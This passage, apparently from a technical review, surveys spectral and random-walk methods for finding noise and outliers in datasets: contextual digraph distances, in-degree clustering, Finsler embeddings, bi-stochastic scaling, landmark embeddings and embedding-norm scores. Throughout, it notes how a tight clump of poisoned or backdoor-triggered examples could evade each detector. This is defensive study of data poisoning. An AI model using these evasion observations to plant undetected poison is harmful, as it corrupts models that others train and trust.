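Chung's digraph Laplacian is I − Θ. It is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular. The embedding uses the eigenvectors of Θ with the largest eigenvalues, except the first. These are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. Zhao and colleagues derive another Laplacian by combining small ones computed on each neighbourhood, but they use Chung's in their calculations for convenience.

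If we write each entry of an eigenvector as yᵢ = √πᵢ gᵢ, its eigenvalue is

λ = ½ Σᵢⱼ πᵢPᵢⱼ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² / Σᵢ πᵢgᵢ².

This is the roughness formula from the first section, but with edge weights πᵢPᵢⱼ, the share of all steps that go from i to j. Chung calls these weights a circulation because the total flow into each node equals the total flow out. Because each weight includes πᵢ, an edge that starts at a rarely visited point has little influence, even if its weight in W is large.

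Chung also generalises the link between eigenvalues and clusters. Let h be the smallest share of flow that leaves any group of nodes, measured relative to the less visited side of the split. If λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, then h²/2 ≤ λ ≤ 2h. For example, if λ is 0.01, then h is at most about 0.14, so at least one group has a share that small.

### Why outliers land near the origin

Seven points on a line show the effect. Three form a cluster at 0, 1 and 2, three form another at 10, 11 and 12, and a noise point lies at 6. With K = 2, the nearest neighbours of each clean point are in its own cluster. The noise point's nearest neighbours are 2 and 10, one in each cluster, but it is not among the two nearest neighbours of either.

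If all edges were undirected with weight 1 and there were no random jumps, the noise point would connect the two clusters and raise the first non-trivial eigenvalue from 0 to 0.12. With directed edges and a 1% chance of a jump, that eigenvalue is about 0.010 with or without the noise point, entirely because of the jumps. The walker spends 0.14% of its time at the noise point and about 17% at each clean point, so it rarely crosses between the clusters through the noise point.

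The same low visit rate moves outliers towards the origin. Rearranging the eigenvalue equation gives

gᵢ = (average of g where i points + average of g where i is pointed from) / (2(1 − λ)),

with both averages weighted by flow. For a point that the walker reaches only by jumping, the second average is zero, because the values of g balance to zero over the whole walk. When λ is small, its g is therefore about half the average for the points on its own list. The embedding then multiplies g by √πᵢ, which is tiny. If the noise point in the example were at 5, so that both its neighbours were in the left cluster, its coordinate on the axis that separates the clusters would be about 4% of a typical left-cluster coordinate.

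This effect depends on the scaling. Dividing each coordinate by √πᵢ, as some versions of spectral embedding do, would move the outlier from 4% of the cluster's coordinate to about half. A defender who uses closeness to the origin as a warning sign has to keep the original scaling.

In real data, noise points often appear on one another's neighbour lists, so the walker can reach them without a jump, but it still visits them less often. *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs* (Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola, 2014) proves that a walk on a directed nearest-neighbour graph drifts towards dense regions. As the number of points grows, the chance of being at a given point becomes proportional to the local density raised to the power 1 + 2/d, where d is the dimension. In three dimensions, a point where the data are a tenth as dense gets about 2% as many visits. The theorem assumes edges of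 equal weight, large neighbour lists and a smoothly varying density, so it is only a rough guide to a walk with contextual weights and sudden changes in density between surface and noise.

By the same reasoning, the method will miss a group of more than K poisoned examples that are closer to one another than to anything else. They fill one another's lists, so the walker can leave the group only by jumping. The stationary equation then implies that the walker visits them, on average, at least as often as the average example. They form an ordinary-looking cluster instead of landing near the origin. A later section describes another method that places compact anomalies far from the origin.

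### Tests on cylinders, digits and faces

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues sampled 800 points from each of two half-cylinders in three dimensions. They added 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,600 scattered noise points, so in the hardest case half of the data were noise. They set K to 10 and fixed the number of groups at three, one for each surface and one for the noise.

In the embedding, each half-cylinder lay in its own linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and the noise gathered around the origin. Zhao and colleagues first labelled the points nearest the origin as noise, then separated the rest with an algorithm that finds linear subspaces. Their plots show that the method recovered both surfaces at all four noise levels with the coding length, and did similarly well with the centroid. Two standard spectral clustering methods failed with 800 noise points.

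They judged these results from the plots and reported no error rates. They also gave no rule for how close to the origin a point must be to count as noise. The two standard methods use both Euclidean distances and undirected graphs, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the new method produced these results. Testing a directed graph with Euclidean weights would have shown whether the contextual distance was needed.

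In another test on the same data, they labelled one point on a half-cylinder and ranked all the others by how likely they were to belong to the same surface. The scores are

s = (I − αΘ)⁻¹v = v + αΘv + α²Θ²v + …,

where v is 1 for the labelled point and 0 elsewhere. Each successive term spreads the label one step further through the graph, and α controls how quickly the influence fades. The 800 highest-ranked points closely matched the labelled surface at every noise level, although choosing exactly 800 requires knowing how many points the surface has.

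The test on real data used all 3,177 images of the digits 1, 2 and 3 in the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In a comparison by eye, as before, the three digits formed clearer and more compact groups than with ordinary spectral clustering. The images farthest from the origin were well-formed digits, and the nearest were poorly written ones. That is encouraging for anomaly detection, but a badly written 2 with the right label is a valid training example. No labels marked which images were bad, so the test cannot give a false positive rate.

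The only experiment with reported accuracy used 980 faces of 26 people, cropped from family photographs. Zhao and colleagues converted each face into features designed to separate people, labelled a few faces of one person and counted how many of the top 50 results showed the same person. They ran 200 trials for each of five family members. Contextual distances gave higher average accuracy than an existing ranking method with Euclidean distances. Accuracy changed little when they varied K and α for one of the five. This shows that the graph helps find similar faces, but the task did not involve removing bad data.

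None of these experiments tested adversarial noise, which a later section considers. The noise in the half-cylinder test was random. Microsoft, where the three researchers worked, received a patent in 2011 titled *Method for modeling data structures by creating digraphs through contexual distances*. The patent includes removing the points near the origin to isolate the structure in the data, and it relies on the same digit and face examples.

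### Clustering by in-degree

The stationary distribution measures how often a walker arrives at a point. *Homophilic Clustering by Locally Asymmetric Geometry* (Zhao and Tang, 2014) uses a related measure that needs no eigenvectors. It connects each point to its k nearest neighbours with directed edges weighted by similarity, which can be an ordinary function of distance, and adds a self-edge of weight 1. It then compares each point's t-step in-degree, the total weight of the paths of length t that end there, with its t-step out-degree, the total weight of the paths of length t that start there. The weight of a path is the product of its edge weights.

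In the seven-point example, each point has two neighbours and a self-edge, so 3ᵗ paths of length t start at each point. Only one path of that length ends at the noise point, the one that repeats its self-edge t times. If every edge has weight 1, the noise point's ratio of in-degree to out-degree is 1/3 after one step and 1/81 after four, while the ratio for the clean points stays at 1 or above. Longer paths therefore make the contrast much sharper.

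Zhao and Tang treat points with a ratio of at least 1 as the cores of clusters. As t grows, sparse groups drop below this level one after another, starting with scattered noise. They stop when the noise has just dropped out and measure the local density of each remaining point by its average similarity to its neighbours. They use the lowest density among these core points as the threshold and treat every point below it as noise. In an artificial example with five clusters in heavy noise, the noise dropped out at t = 4. They used t = 67 to extract the cores for the final clustering, because longer paths gave cores of better shape.

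The clustering was tested on three image collections and scored by normalised mutual information, which is 100% when the clusters match the true classes exactly. All the graph-based methods used the same directed graph.

| Data | In-degree clustering | Best spectral method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,028 faces of 466 people | 97.3% | 92.4% | 98.1% |
| 7,200 photographs of 100 objects | 97.2% | 81.9% | 91.0% |
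| 70,000 handwritten digits | 81.4% | 66.9% | 54.6% |

These scores are strong evidence that path counts on a directed graph can find classes in real images. They are weaker evidence of noise removal, because Zhao and Tang did not plant bad images in the three collections and count how many the threshold caught. Zhao and Tang do describe a set of web search results in which irrelevant images fell into the weakest group. In the same set, many copies of one image, in the same or different sizes, formed their own small group.

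Near-identical examples have many strong paths among themselves, so their in-degrees are high and their local density is well above a threshold set for scattered noise. Because the rule is designed to remove sparse points, it can discard rare valid examples while keeping a dense group of poisoned ones.

### Keeping direction in the final map

Zhao, Lin and Tang use edge direction to calculate how often the walker visits each point, but Θ then averages the two directions of every edge. For example, the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 gives the same Θ as its reverse. The final map therefore shows how strongly two points are linked but not which one pointed to the other.

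One way to keep this information in a spectral method is to use complex numbers. Wang, Kitimoon and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering and Signal Denoising on Digraphs*, start from the table A of directed edge weights and form the matrix

a(A + Aᵀ) + b(A − Aᵀ)i,

where i is the square root of −1. The first part records how strongly two nodes are connected and the second records the imbalance between the two directions, with a and b setting their relative importance. The matrix is Hermitian, the complex counterpart of symmetric, so its eigenvalues are still real. Reversing every arrow changes the sign of the second part. Wang and colleagues use the matrix to cluster networks and to clean up noisy values attached to their nodes. Finding nodes that are themselves noise is a different task, which they did not test.

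Another approach changes the space in which the map is drawn. On an ordinary map, the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. Finsler geometry drops this requirement, so that distance can behave like travel time on a river, where going upstream takes longer. Dagès, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Finsler Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, propose a simple version for embeddings:

d(x, y) = ‖y − x‖ + ω·(y − x),

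where ω is a fixed vector of length less than 1. The first term is the ordinary distance. The second adds a cost for moving in the direction of ω and gives a discount for moving against it. Shortest paths are still straight lines, and distances at right angles to ω are the same both ways. If the data have no asymmetry and fit an ordinary map, the embedding lies flat and the extra dimension along ω goes unused.

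That method needed data with a built-in direction, such as river currents or links in a network. In *Harnessing Data Asymmetry*, Dagès, Weber and colleagues (2026) extend it to ordinary collections of points. They note that t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for plotting high-dimensional data, already calculate asymmetric similarities. Both methods scale the distances from each point by the typical spacing σᵢ around it, so the similarity between two points depends on which one it is measured from. Both then combine the two values into one because an ordinary map can't represent both, and this loses the information about density.

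Suppose two points are 1 unit apart, one in a dense region with a spacing of 0.5 and the other in a sparse region with a spacing of 2. The scaled distance is 1/0.5 = 2 from the dense point to the sparse one and 1/2 = 0.5 in the other direction. Averaging gives 1.25 both ways, but a Finsler map can keep both values. Let ω point straight up with length 0.75, and place the sparse point 0.75 across from the dense one and 1 above it. The straight line between them has length 1.25, so the Finsler distance is 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 going up to the sparse point and 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 coming back down.

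Points in sparse regions therefore sit higher in the map than points in dense ones. Dagès and colleagues show this on a disk of 300 points that are denser at the centre, and on the latitudes and longitudes of 2,000 US cities. Cities are sparser in mountainous areas, so their map reflects the terrain even though the data contain no altitudes. Height could be a warning sign of anomalies, much like closeness to the origin in the contextual method. Like any density measure, though, it could miss a tight cluster of poisoned points, because they would sit low in the map.

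The 2026 experiments also cover 16 labelled datasets, 15 of them image collections, including more than a million images from ImageNet. Dagès and colleagues clustered each embedding and compared the clusters with the true classes. Their Finsler version of UMAP scored better than ordinary UMAP on every dataset and every label-based measure. They ran the Finsler version of t-SNE only on the smaller datasets, where it also scored better than ordinary t-SNE, except for some near-ties on one collection of flower images. The Finsler maps in this comparison had three coordinates, one more than the ordinary maps. The experiments tested how well the maps separate classes and didn't include planted noise or poison.

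Unlike spectral embeddings, Finsler embeddings generally do not take their coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix. They therefore need iterative optimisation, and the stability bounds in the previous section do not apply to them. The embedding also has only one direction of asymmetry, so if density and another factor both make the distances asymmetric, their effects appear on the same axis.

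## Which other ways of building the graph resist noise, and what is proved about them?

The evidence that contextual distances resist noise is experimental, but several other ways of building the graph have proofs, each for a particular kind of noise. These proofs all assume that the noise follows a fixed probability model, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts to the detector. A later section covers guarantees against adversarial nodes.

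### Distances along paths

The two ends of a long, thin cluster can be farther apart than two separate clusters. The longest-leg path distance avoids this problem by measuring steps. It considers every path from one point to another through the data and picks the path whose longest step is shortest:

ρ(x, y) = min over paths from x to y of the longest step on the path.

Suppose one cluster lies at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and another at 6, 7, 8 and 9. The ordinary distance from 0 to 3 is the same as from 3 to 6. The longest-leg distance is 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 3 between any two points in different clusters.

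A stray point at 4.5 cuts the distance between the clusters to 1.5, because a path can now cross the gap in two steps. Little, Maggioni and Murphy (2017), in *Path-Based Spectral Clustering*, therefore delete such points first. They use longest-leg distance to find each point's k-th nearest neighbour, and drop the point if the distance to that neighbour exceeds a threshold θ. With k = 2, this distance is 1 for every cluster point and 1.5 for the stray one. Any θ between these values removes the stray point and restores the gap.

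Their theorem assumes that the clusters are thin tubes around d-dimensional surfaces in a D-dimensional space, with clear gaps between them, and that noise points are spread evenly over the rest of the space. If the smallest cluster has n points, the number of noise points may be as large as a constant times

n^a, where a = D/(d + 1) × k/(k + 1).

For suitable choices of θ and the Gaussian scale, the largest gap between eigenvalues then gives the right number of clusters with high probability, and spectral clustering labels every cluster point correctly. For curves in 10 dimensions with k = 4, the exponent is 4, so doubling the size of the clusters allows 16 times as much noise. High dimension helps because evenly scattered points are far apart, while points on a low-dimensional surface stay close together. Noise points within θ of a cluster are not deleted, but the theorem's measure of accuracy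 excludes them.

The method fails when noise is concentrated. Points at 4 and 5 would complete a chain of steps of length 1 and merge the two clusters. Little and colleagues show the same failure for two balls joined by a dense bridge containing only a small share of the data, and they call such noise adversarial. A group of more than k poisoned points within θ of one another would also survive the deletion. Speed is less of a problem because their approximate algorithm takes time roughly proportional to n log n when the numbers of neighbours stay fixed.

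### Uneven density and uneven noise

A single Gaussian scale does not suit data whose density varies. If neighbours are 0.5 apart in one region and 2 apart in another, a scale of t = 1 gives them weights of 0.78 and 0.02. Local scaling, also known as the self-tuning kernel, uses a separate scale for each point:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (σᵢσⱼ)),

where σᵢ is usually the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour. If σ equals the spacing in each region, both weights become 0.37.

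Cheng and Landa (2022), in *Bi-stochastically normalized graph Laplacian*, cite a proof that, for clean data, a graph with local scaling approximates the surface's own Laplacian, the continuous counterpart of L, as quickly as one with a fixed Gaussian scale. On a two-dimensional surface the error falls roughly as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Noise breaks local scaling because it also inflates the distances that determine σᵢ. In *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*, Li, Kluger and Landa (2025) tested local scaling on 4,000 points from two separate circles in 10,000 dimensions, with noise that varied along each circle. The leading eigenvectors wrongly indicated that the circles were connected.

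As in the calculation by El Karoui and Wu, uneven noise in high dimensions adds about rᵢ + rⱼ to the squared distance between points i and j, where rᵢ is the squared length of the noise vector at i. The Gaussian turns this sum into a product, so the noise multiplies the weight wᵢⱼ by one factor for i and another for j. Bi-stochastic scaling cancels both factors. It removes the self-edges and replaces each remaining weight with ηᵢwᵢⱼηⱼ, where the positive numbers ηᵢ are chosen so that every row and column sums to 1. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds these numbers by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns.

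For example, suppose three clean points have weights of 0.5 between each pair, and noise at point 3 shrinks its two weights to 0.05. Dividing each row by its sum, as is usual, gives a random walker at point 1 a 9% chance of stepping to point 3, instead of the clean 50%. If points 1, 2 and 3 are given the factors 1, 1 and 10, multiplying each weight by the factors of its two points restores all three weights to 0.5.

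Cheng and Landa allow a large share of the points to be noisy, and the noise may differ in size from point to point. The noise vectors must be nearly perpendicular to one another and to the data, as independent random vectors are in high dimensions. Under these conditions, they prove that applying the rescaled graph Laplacian to any fixed smooth function gives approximately the same result as applying the Laplacian of the clean surface. They leave open whether the eigenvectors converge, so the theorem doesn't cover the spectral embedding.

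Experiments suggest that bi-stochastic scaling also makes the embedding robust to noise. One experiment put 1,000 points from a circle into 2,000 dimensions and added uneven noise, with a chance of corruption of up to 95%. The mean squared error of the first two non-constant eigenvectors was 0.127 with a standard normalisation and 0.004 with bi-stochastic scaling. With even noise, the errors were closer, at 0.009 and 0.003.

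This success makes the embedding less useful for finding outliers, because each noisy point lands roughly where its clean version would have been. The scaling factors reveal the noise instead. In another test with 10% outliers, they were much larger for the outliers than for the clean points.

Li and colleagues report that bi-stochastic scaling is numerically unstable at small Gaussian scales, needs tuning and performs poorly when density varies. They instead estimate each rᵢ and subtract it from the distances. This requires pairs of points that are truly close, but a point's apparent nearest neighbour may just be a point with little noise. They therefore match all the points at once, so that every point has one partner and is the partner of one point, and choose the matching with the smallest total squared distance. The noise adds the same amount, 2Σᵢrᵢ, to every possible matching, so it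 hardly affects which one is best.

A second round with the first pairs forbidden gives each point another partner. If a and b are the partners of i, and d is the noisy distance, the estimate is

r̂ᵢ = ½ (d(i, a)² + d(i, b)² − d(a, b)²).

Suppose the clean versions of i, a and b coincide and their noise values are 1, 4 and 9. The noisy squared distances are then 5 between i and a, 10 between i and b, and 13 between a and b. The formula gives ½(5 + 10 − 13) = 1, which is the noise value of i.

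Li and colleagues assume that the noise vectors are independent, average to zero, have no heavy tails and do not concentrate in a few directions. The noise may depend on the clean point and be larger than the clean data. If the clean points lie on a low-dimensional surface, the average error in the corrected squared distances goes to zero as the sample size and the number of dimensions grow. They also bound the error in a Gaussian affinity matrix built from these distances. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, this also bounds the error in the eigenvectors when the gap between eigenvalues is large enough.

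In a test with 1,000 points on a circle in 10,000 dimensions, the correction more than tripled the share of true neighbours found, for neighbour lists of up to 40 points. But the method requires the distance between every pair of points, or about 500 billion distances for a million examples.

The bound applies to the average error, so the error for an individual point can still be large. If i is a rare valid example at squared distance s from two partners that are close to each other, the formula gives rᵢ + s instead of rᵢ. The correction then treats the example's rarity as noise and moves it towards the common examples.

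A backdoor trigger can cause the opposite error. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector v to every poisoned image. Unlike perpendicular displacements, these cancel in the distance between two poisoned images. If the poisoned images become one another's partners, their estimated noise is close to zero, so they would look clean by that measure even though they may still form a visible clump.

### Wrong edges and extreme weights

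Instead of adjusting every weight, a defender can delete the edges that look wrong. Bojchevski, Matkovic and Günnemann (2017), in *Robust Spectral Clustering for Noisy Data*, assume that only a few edges are corrupted. Their method computes the spectral embedding, deletes the most suspicious edges and repeats both steps until the result stops improving. The user sets the maximum number of deletions and the minimum number of edges each node must keep. In the simplest version, based on L, the score of an edge is

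wᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ contains the spectral coordinates of node i. An edge is suspicious if it has a large weight but joins points that are far apart in the embedding.

In the earlier example with a noise point between two triangles, the first non-constant eigenvector of L is 1 at nodes 1 and 2, 0.8 at node 3, 0 at the noise point, and the negatives of these values in the other triangle.

| Edge | Weight | Score |
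|---|---|---|
| Node 3 or 4 to the noise point | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Node 3 to node 4 | 0.1 | 0.256 |
| Node 3 to node 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Node 1 to node 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the method may delete two edges and every node must keep at least one, it first cuts one of the noise point's edges. It can't cut the other, so it cuts the edge between nodes 3 and 4 next. The triangles are now separate, with the noise point attached to one of them.

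In an artificial network with 1,261 corrupted edges (10% of all edges), about the first 1,200 edges the method deleted were all corrupted. It raised normalised mutual information from 46% to 61% on data about genuine and forged banknotes, but made no difference on one set of handwritten digits. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges.

The proofs are much weaker than these results. Choosing the best edges to delete is computationally hard, and greedy selection is only guaranteed to reach 1/√(n + 1) of the best possible total score, about 3% for 1,000 nodes. Even the best possible score would not show that the deleted edges were the corrupted ones. The method also leaves a tight group of poisoned points intact, because edges within the group join points with nearly equal coordinates and so get low scores.

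Cape, Yu and Liao (2024), in *Robust spectral clustering with rank statistics*, note that most robust versions of spectral clustering, including edge removal, lack guarantees of correct clustering. They prove such a guarantee for a simple method that replaces each similarity with its rank among all N pairs, divided by N + 1. For example, four points have six pairs. If the similarities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 1,000,000, the new values are 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7, so the extreme value can no longer dominate the eigenvectors.

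The theorem assumes that the similarities are independent and that each one's distribution depends only on the groups of its two points. The distributions can be so heavy-tailed that they have no mean. If ranks differ enough between groups, the share of points that the method assigns to the wrong group goes to zero as the dataset grows. Under further conditions, the chance of misplacing any particular point also goes to zero.

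These assumptions suit networks with separately measured links better than graphs built from feature vectors, where corrupting one example changes all of its similarities together. Gaussian weights also never exceed 1, so there are no extreme values for ranking to reduce. Ranking the weights is equivalent to ranking the distances, so if noise has made a distant point look closer than a true neighbour, it will still rank as closer.

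### Fewer comparisons and fewer coordinates

Another approach avoids comparing the examples with one another directly. Roseland, introduced by Shen and Wu (2020), in *Scalability and Robustness of Spectral Embedding*, compares each example only with a small set of m landmark points. A walker must go through a landmark to get from one example to another, so the affinity between examples i and j is

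wᵢⱼ = Σₖ K(xᵢ, yₖ) K(yₖ, xⱼ),

where the yₖ are the landmarks and K is a Gaussian. The method never has to compute this n × n table. It gets the embedding from the singular vectors of the much smaller n × m table of affinities to landmarks, after normalising it.

With a million examples and 1,000 landmarks, the smaller table has a billion entries instead of a trillion. For n examples and m landmarks, the number of operations grows as nm², which here is a million times smaller than the n³ for a full eigendecomposition. Shen and Wu embedded 1.28 million points in about two and a half minutes on a four-core computer, using roughly 70 landmarks.

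Their robustness theorem assumes that the noise is independent, averages to zero and has the same covariance at every example, and that the number of dimensions q grows in proportion to n. The noisy embedding approaches the clean one if the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate falls slightly faster than q^(−1/4) and the Gaussian scale does not shrink too quickly. The total noise in each example can therefore grow without limit while the clean surface stays the same size. Clean landmarks, such as those measured with better equipment, tighten the bound.

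Landmarks also prevent some small groups from dominating an eigenvector. Two copies of a corrupted record no longer have a strong direct edge, and a random walk at one of them has to leave through a landmark. The same property can hide poisoned examples, because a group that contains no landmarks can't form its own cluster. If a defender picks 1,000 landmarks at random from a million examples, there is a 78% chance that a group of 250 poisoned examples contains none of them.

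In *Adaptive Sparsity-Aware Projection-Assisted Spectral Embedding for High-Dimensional Noisy Data with Nonlinear Structures*, Hu, Ding and Kang (2026) discard coordinates instead of comparisons. They assume that the clean signal is concentrated in a few directions of a known basis, such as wavelets for images, while the noise is spread over all of them. They measure the variance of the data in each direction and estimate the noise variance from the lowest-variance directions. They then build a Gaussian affinity matrix using only the directions whose variance is at least 1.5 times this estimate.

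This would help greatly with the noisy circle in 50 dimensions if the circle lay along two of the basis directions. Those two directions would each have a variance of about 0.56, and the other 48 about 0.06, so the method would keep only those two. The average noise in a squared distance would fall from 6.25 to 0.25.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the embedding converges to one determined by the clean signal, even in some cases where the noise is stronger than the signal. The method helps little when the signal is spread over most directions. It can also discard evidence of a backdoor. If 1% of the images contain a trigger that shifts one otherwise uninformative coordinate by a, the variance of that coordinate rises by only about 0.0099a². The method would discard the coordinate unless the shift were at least seven times the standard deviation of the noise.

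### Noise models and guarantees

| Method | Noise assumed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Longest-leg path distance | Points scattered evenly between thin, well-separated clusters | Right number of clusters and right labels for cluster points |
| Local scaling | None | Approximates the surface's Laplacian on clean data |
| Bi-stochastic scaling | Nearly perpendicular noise vectors of varying size | Laplacian approximately right on fixed smooth functions; eigenvectors open |
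| Corrected distances | Independent noise of varying size, without heavy tails | Average error in squared distances goes to zero |
| Edge removal | A few corrupted edges | None for finding the right edges |
| Ranks | Independent similarities, possibly with heavy tails | Right group for almost all points |
| Landmarks (Roseland) | Independent noise with the same covariance everywhere | Noisy embedding approaches the clean one |
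| Adaptive projection | Diffuse noise around a signal concentrated in a few known directions | Embedding converges to that of the clean signal |

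## How does an embedding become a score for each example?

A spectral embedding gives each example a position, but a filter needs one number per example and a rule for which values to remove. The rule is not obvious, because some kinds of noisy examples have unusually small coordinates and others have unusually large ones.

### Visits by a random walk

One of the simplest scores is how often a random walker visits an example. Moonesinghe and Tan, in *Outlier Detection Using Random Walks*, treat the least visited examples as outliers. Their method, OutRank, links every pair of examples with an undirected edge weighted by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. At each step the walker has a 10% chance of jumping to a random example. In their smallest test, nine points form a square grid and two lie apart from it. The walker spends 7.6% and 8.4% of its time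 at the two outliers and between 9.1% and 9.4% at each of the others.

The contextual method treats closeness to the origin as a warning sign. This closeness partly measures the same thing, because the method multiplies each coordinate by the square root of the visit rate. Zhao and colleagues noticed the pattern in their plots but did not prove it.

OutRank aims to catch both single outliers and small groups of them. Suppose there are 400 clean examples and 20 outliers, with a similarity of 1 between examples in the same group and 0.2 between examples in different groups. Every example has edges to all the others, so an outlier's total similarity is 99 and a clean example's is 403. The walker visits each outlier about a third as often as each clean example. But if the similarity between groups were 0, the walker would visit every example equally often, so an isolated group would look normal,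 as in the contextual method.

Moonesinghe and Tan also tested a second version, which replaces the cosine with the number of similar examples that two examples share. On 11,000 network-traffic records with 1,000 outliers, 90% of the records this version flagged were outliers. The figure was 1% for a standard method based on distance and 25% for one based on local density. In each test, Moonesinghe and Tan flagged exactly as many examples as there were true outliers, a number a defender would not know.

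*Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) points out that OutRank fails when clean examples are too sparse to resemble one another. For example, photographs of one face under different lighting can be far apart even though they all lie near the same low-dimensional subspace. The paper's method instead approximates each example as a weighted sum of a few others and draws a directed edge from it to each example in the sum. Clean examples should need only other clean examples, whereas outliers usually need both clean examples and other outliers, so a random walk along these edges should be able to leave the outliers but not return to them.

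If walkers have a 50% chance of leaving the outliers at each step, only about 0.1% of those that start there remain after ten steps. You et al. average the visits over many steps because a walk that alternates between two points never converges. They prove that the score separates outliers from clean examples if each clean example's sum uses only examples from its own subspace and the clean examples are well enough connected. Poisoned examples could go undetected if their sums used only one another, because a walker that started among them would never leave.

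### Non-leading eigenvectors

Visit rates come from the leading eigenvector of the walk's transition matrix. Wang and Davidson's *Discovering Contexts and Contextual Outliers Using Random Walks in Graphs* also uses later eigenvectors. The signs of each later eigenvector's entries split the graph into two groups, which the paper calls contexts. An example whose entry is near zero belongs clearly to neither group, so the paper calls it a contextual outlier.

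Their transition matrix is the transpose of P, so its eigenvectors have entries vᵢ = dᵢfᵢ, the degree of the node times its usual spectral coordinate. The score is

|vᵢ| / Σⱼ |vⱼ|,

and low values are suspicious. If v is the leading eigenvector, the score is simply the visit rate, so one ranking can include both kinds of outlier.

In the original two triangles, |vᵢ| is 1.97 for the two nodes joined by the weak edge and 2 for the others. Cutting that edge first and then examining each triangle separately would hide this difference. If a noise point lies halfway between the triangles, its value is 0, so the score flags it. But with the isolated noise pair from the earlier example, the two noise points get values of about 1 and the triangle nodes get 0.2 to 0.4, so the clean nodes look more suspicious.

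Wang and Davidson tested the score on labelled data. They split each dataset into contexts and counted the minority-class examples in each context as true outliers, which makes the test similar to finding wrong labels. On six pairs of science newsgroups, 34% to 55% of the articles they flagged were true outliers, compared with 22% to 44% for a simpler method that ranks examples by visit rate within each context separately. The ratio between the two methods' results ranged from about 1.2 to 2. The test favours a score that picks out examples between two groups, because the labels define outliers as examples on the wrong side.

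### The embedding norm

A single eigenvector may not show a small group at all. Cheng and Mishne (2018), in *Spectral Embedding Norm*, therefore add up an example's squared entries over many eigenvectors:

S(x) = Σₖ ψₖ(x)²,

where k runs over a chosen set I of eigenvectors, usually the first |I|. They scale each eigenvector so that

Σₓ d(x) ψₖ(x)² = 1,

where d(x) is the degree of x. Each eigenvector thus has the same total to distribute. If it is concentrated on a few nodes, their squared entries must be large. High values of S are therefore suspicious, whereas low values are suspicious in the two previous methods.

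In Cheng and Mishne's main example, 5,000 points lie in a plane. Most are close to a circle, and 1% form a tight cluster beside it. They start with no edges between the cluster and the circle and gradually raise those edges to full strength. The second eigenvector marks the cluster at first but stops once the edges reach about 1% of full strength. Eigenvectors that vary slowly around the circle have eigenvalues just as small as the cluster's, so they mix with the cluster's eigenvector. The sum of squares over the first 40 eigenvectors still separates the cluster at full strength. If two eigenvectors in the set mix only with each other, their sum of squares at each point stays the same.

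A simplified calculation shows why the cluster's size matters. It assumes that all nodes have the same degree, that no edges join the cluster to the circle, and that one of the 40 eigenvectors belongs to the cluster and the other 39 to the circle. It also assumes that each group's eigenvectors, taken together, are spread evenly over its points. If the cluster contains a share δ of all points, each of its points scores 1/δ and each point on the circle scores 39/(1 − δ), in units of one over the graph's total degree.

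| Cluster's share of points | Cluster score | Circle score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 39 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 20 | 41 |

At 5%, the order reverses and the cluster looks more normal than the circle. A group scores above average only if its share of the eigenvectors exceeds its share of the points. The cluster has one of the 40 eigenvectors, so the crossing is at 2.5%. K equal clusters score above average only if their combined share of the points is below K/|I|.

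This makes rare poison easier to detect. A completely separate clump of 250 examples in a million would score 4,000, compared with 39 for the rest. Clumps of rare but valid examples would score just as high, and hundreds of them could keep the poisoned clump out of the first 40 eigenvectors. Adding more eigenvectors helps only up to a point, because the sum over all n of them is exactly 1/d(x), which depends only on the degree.

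Cheng and Mishne prove that, under three main conditions, a threshold can separate every cluster point from every background point. They state the first two conditions for the graph without edges between the clusters and the background.

- The set I contains one eigenvector for each of the K clusters, nearly constant on that cluster, and the background eigenvectors in the set do not concentrate on a few points.
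- The clusters are small enough. If the eigenvectors are perfectly even, this means

  δ/(1 − δ) × (|I| − K)/K < d_min/d_max,

  where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest degrees. With equal degrees, this gives the crossing in the table.
- The edges between the clusters and the background are weak compared with the gap between the eigenvalues inside and outside the set.

The third condition is very strict. If the degrees are nearly equal, the clusters are tiny and the gap is 0.02, the total weight of the edges between the clusters and the background must be less than about 0.05% of one node's degree. Cheng and Mishne suspect that much weaker conditions would suffice, because the norm also worked in experiments that violated this one.

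In one such experiment, ten clusters made up 10% of 5,000 points. The best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that belong to the clusters with the share of cluster points that are flagged, was above 98%. The method was harder to tune on images. In a striped picture where an anomalous patch covered about 1% of the area, the first 100 eigenvectors mostly described the stripes. The best average F1 score, 85%, came from using 229 eigenvectors. The simplified calculation gives a maximum of 100 for a single cluster of that size, so the patch probably occupied several eigenvectors.

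Two sonar images of sea mines needed different numbers of eigenvectors. One mine stood out clearly with 13, but parts of the seabed had also begun to appear by 100. The other mine appeared with 5, faded into the seabed as more were added, and was clear again with 100. A defender who doesn't know what the anomaly looks like can't check the number this way.

Miller, Beard and colleagues (2014), in *A Spectral Framework for Anomalous Subgraph Detection*, try to make small groups show up in the leading eigenvectors instead of searching later ones. They subtract the number of edges predicted by the nodes' degrees alone, then compute the leading eigenvectors of the result. In a graph with a total degree of 10,000, two nodes of degree 10 should share 0.01 edges on average, so a node in a group of 20 such nodes should have about 0.2 edges within the group. If each has five, the group stands out.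 They found small anomalous groups this way in graphs of Internet traffic and of products bought together. But ordinary classes also have more internal edges than their degrees predict, so they can still displace small groups from the leading eigenvectors.

### Why noise can score high or low

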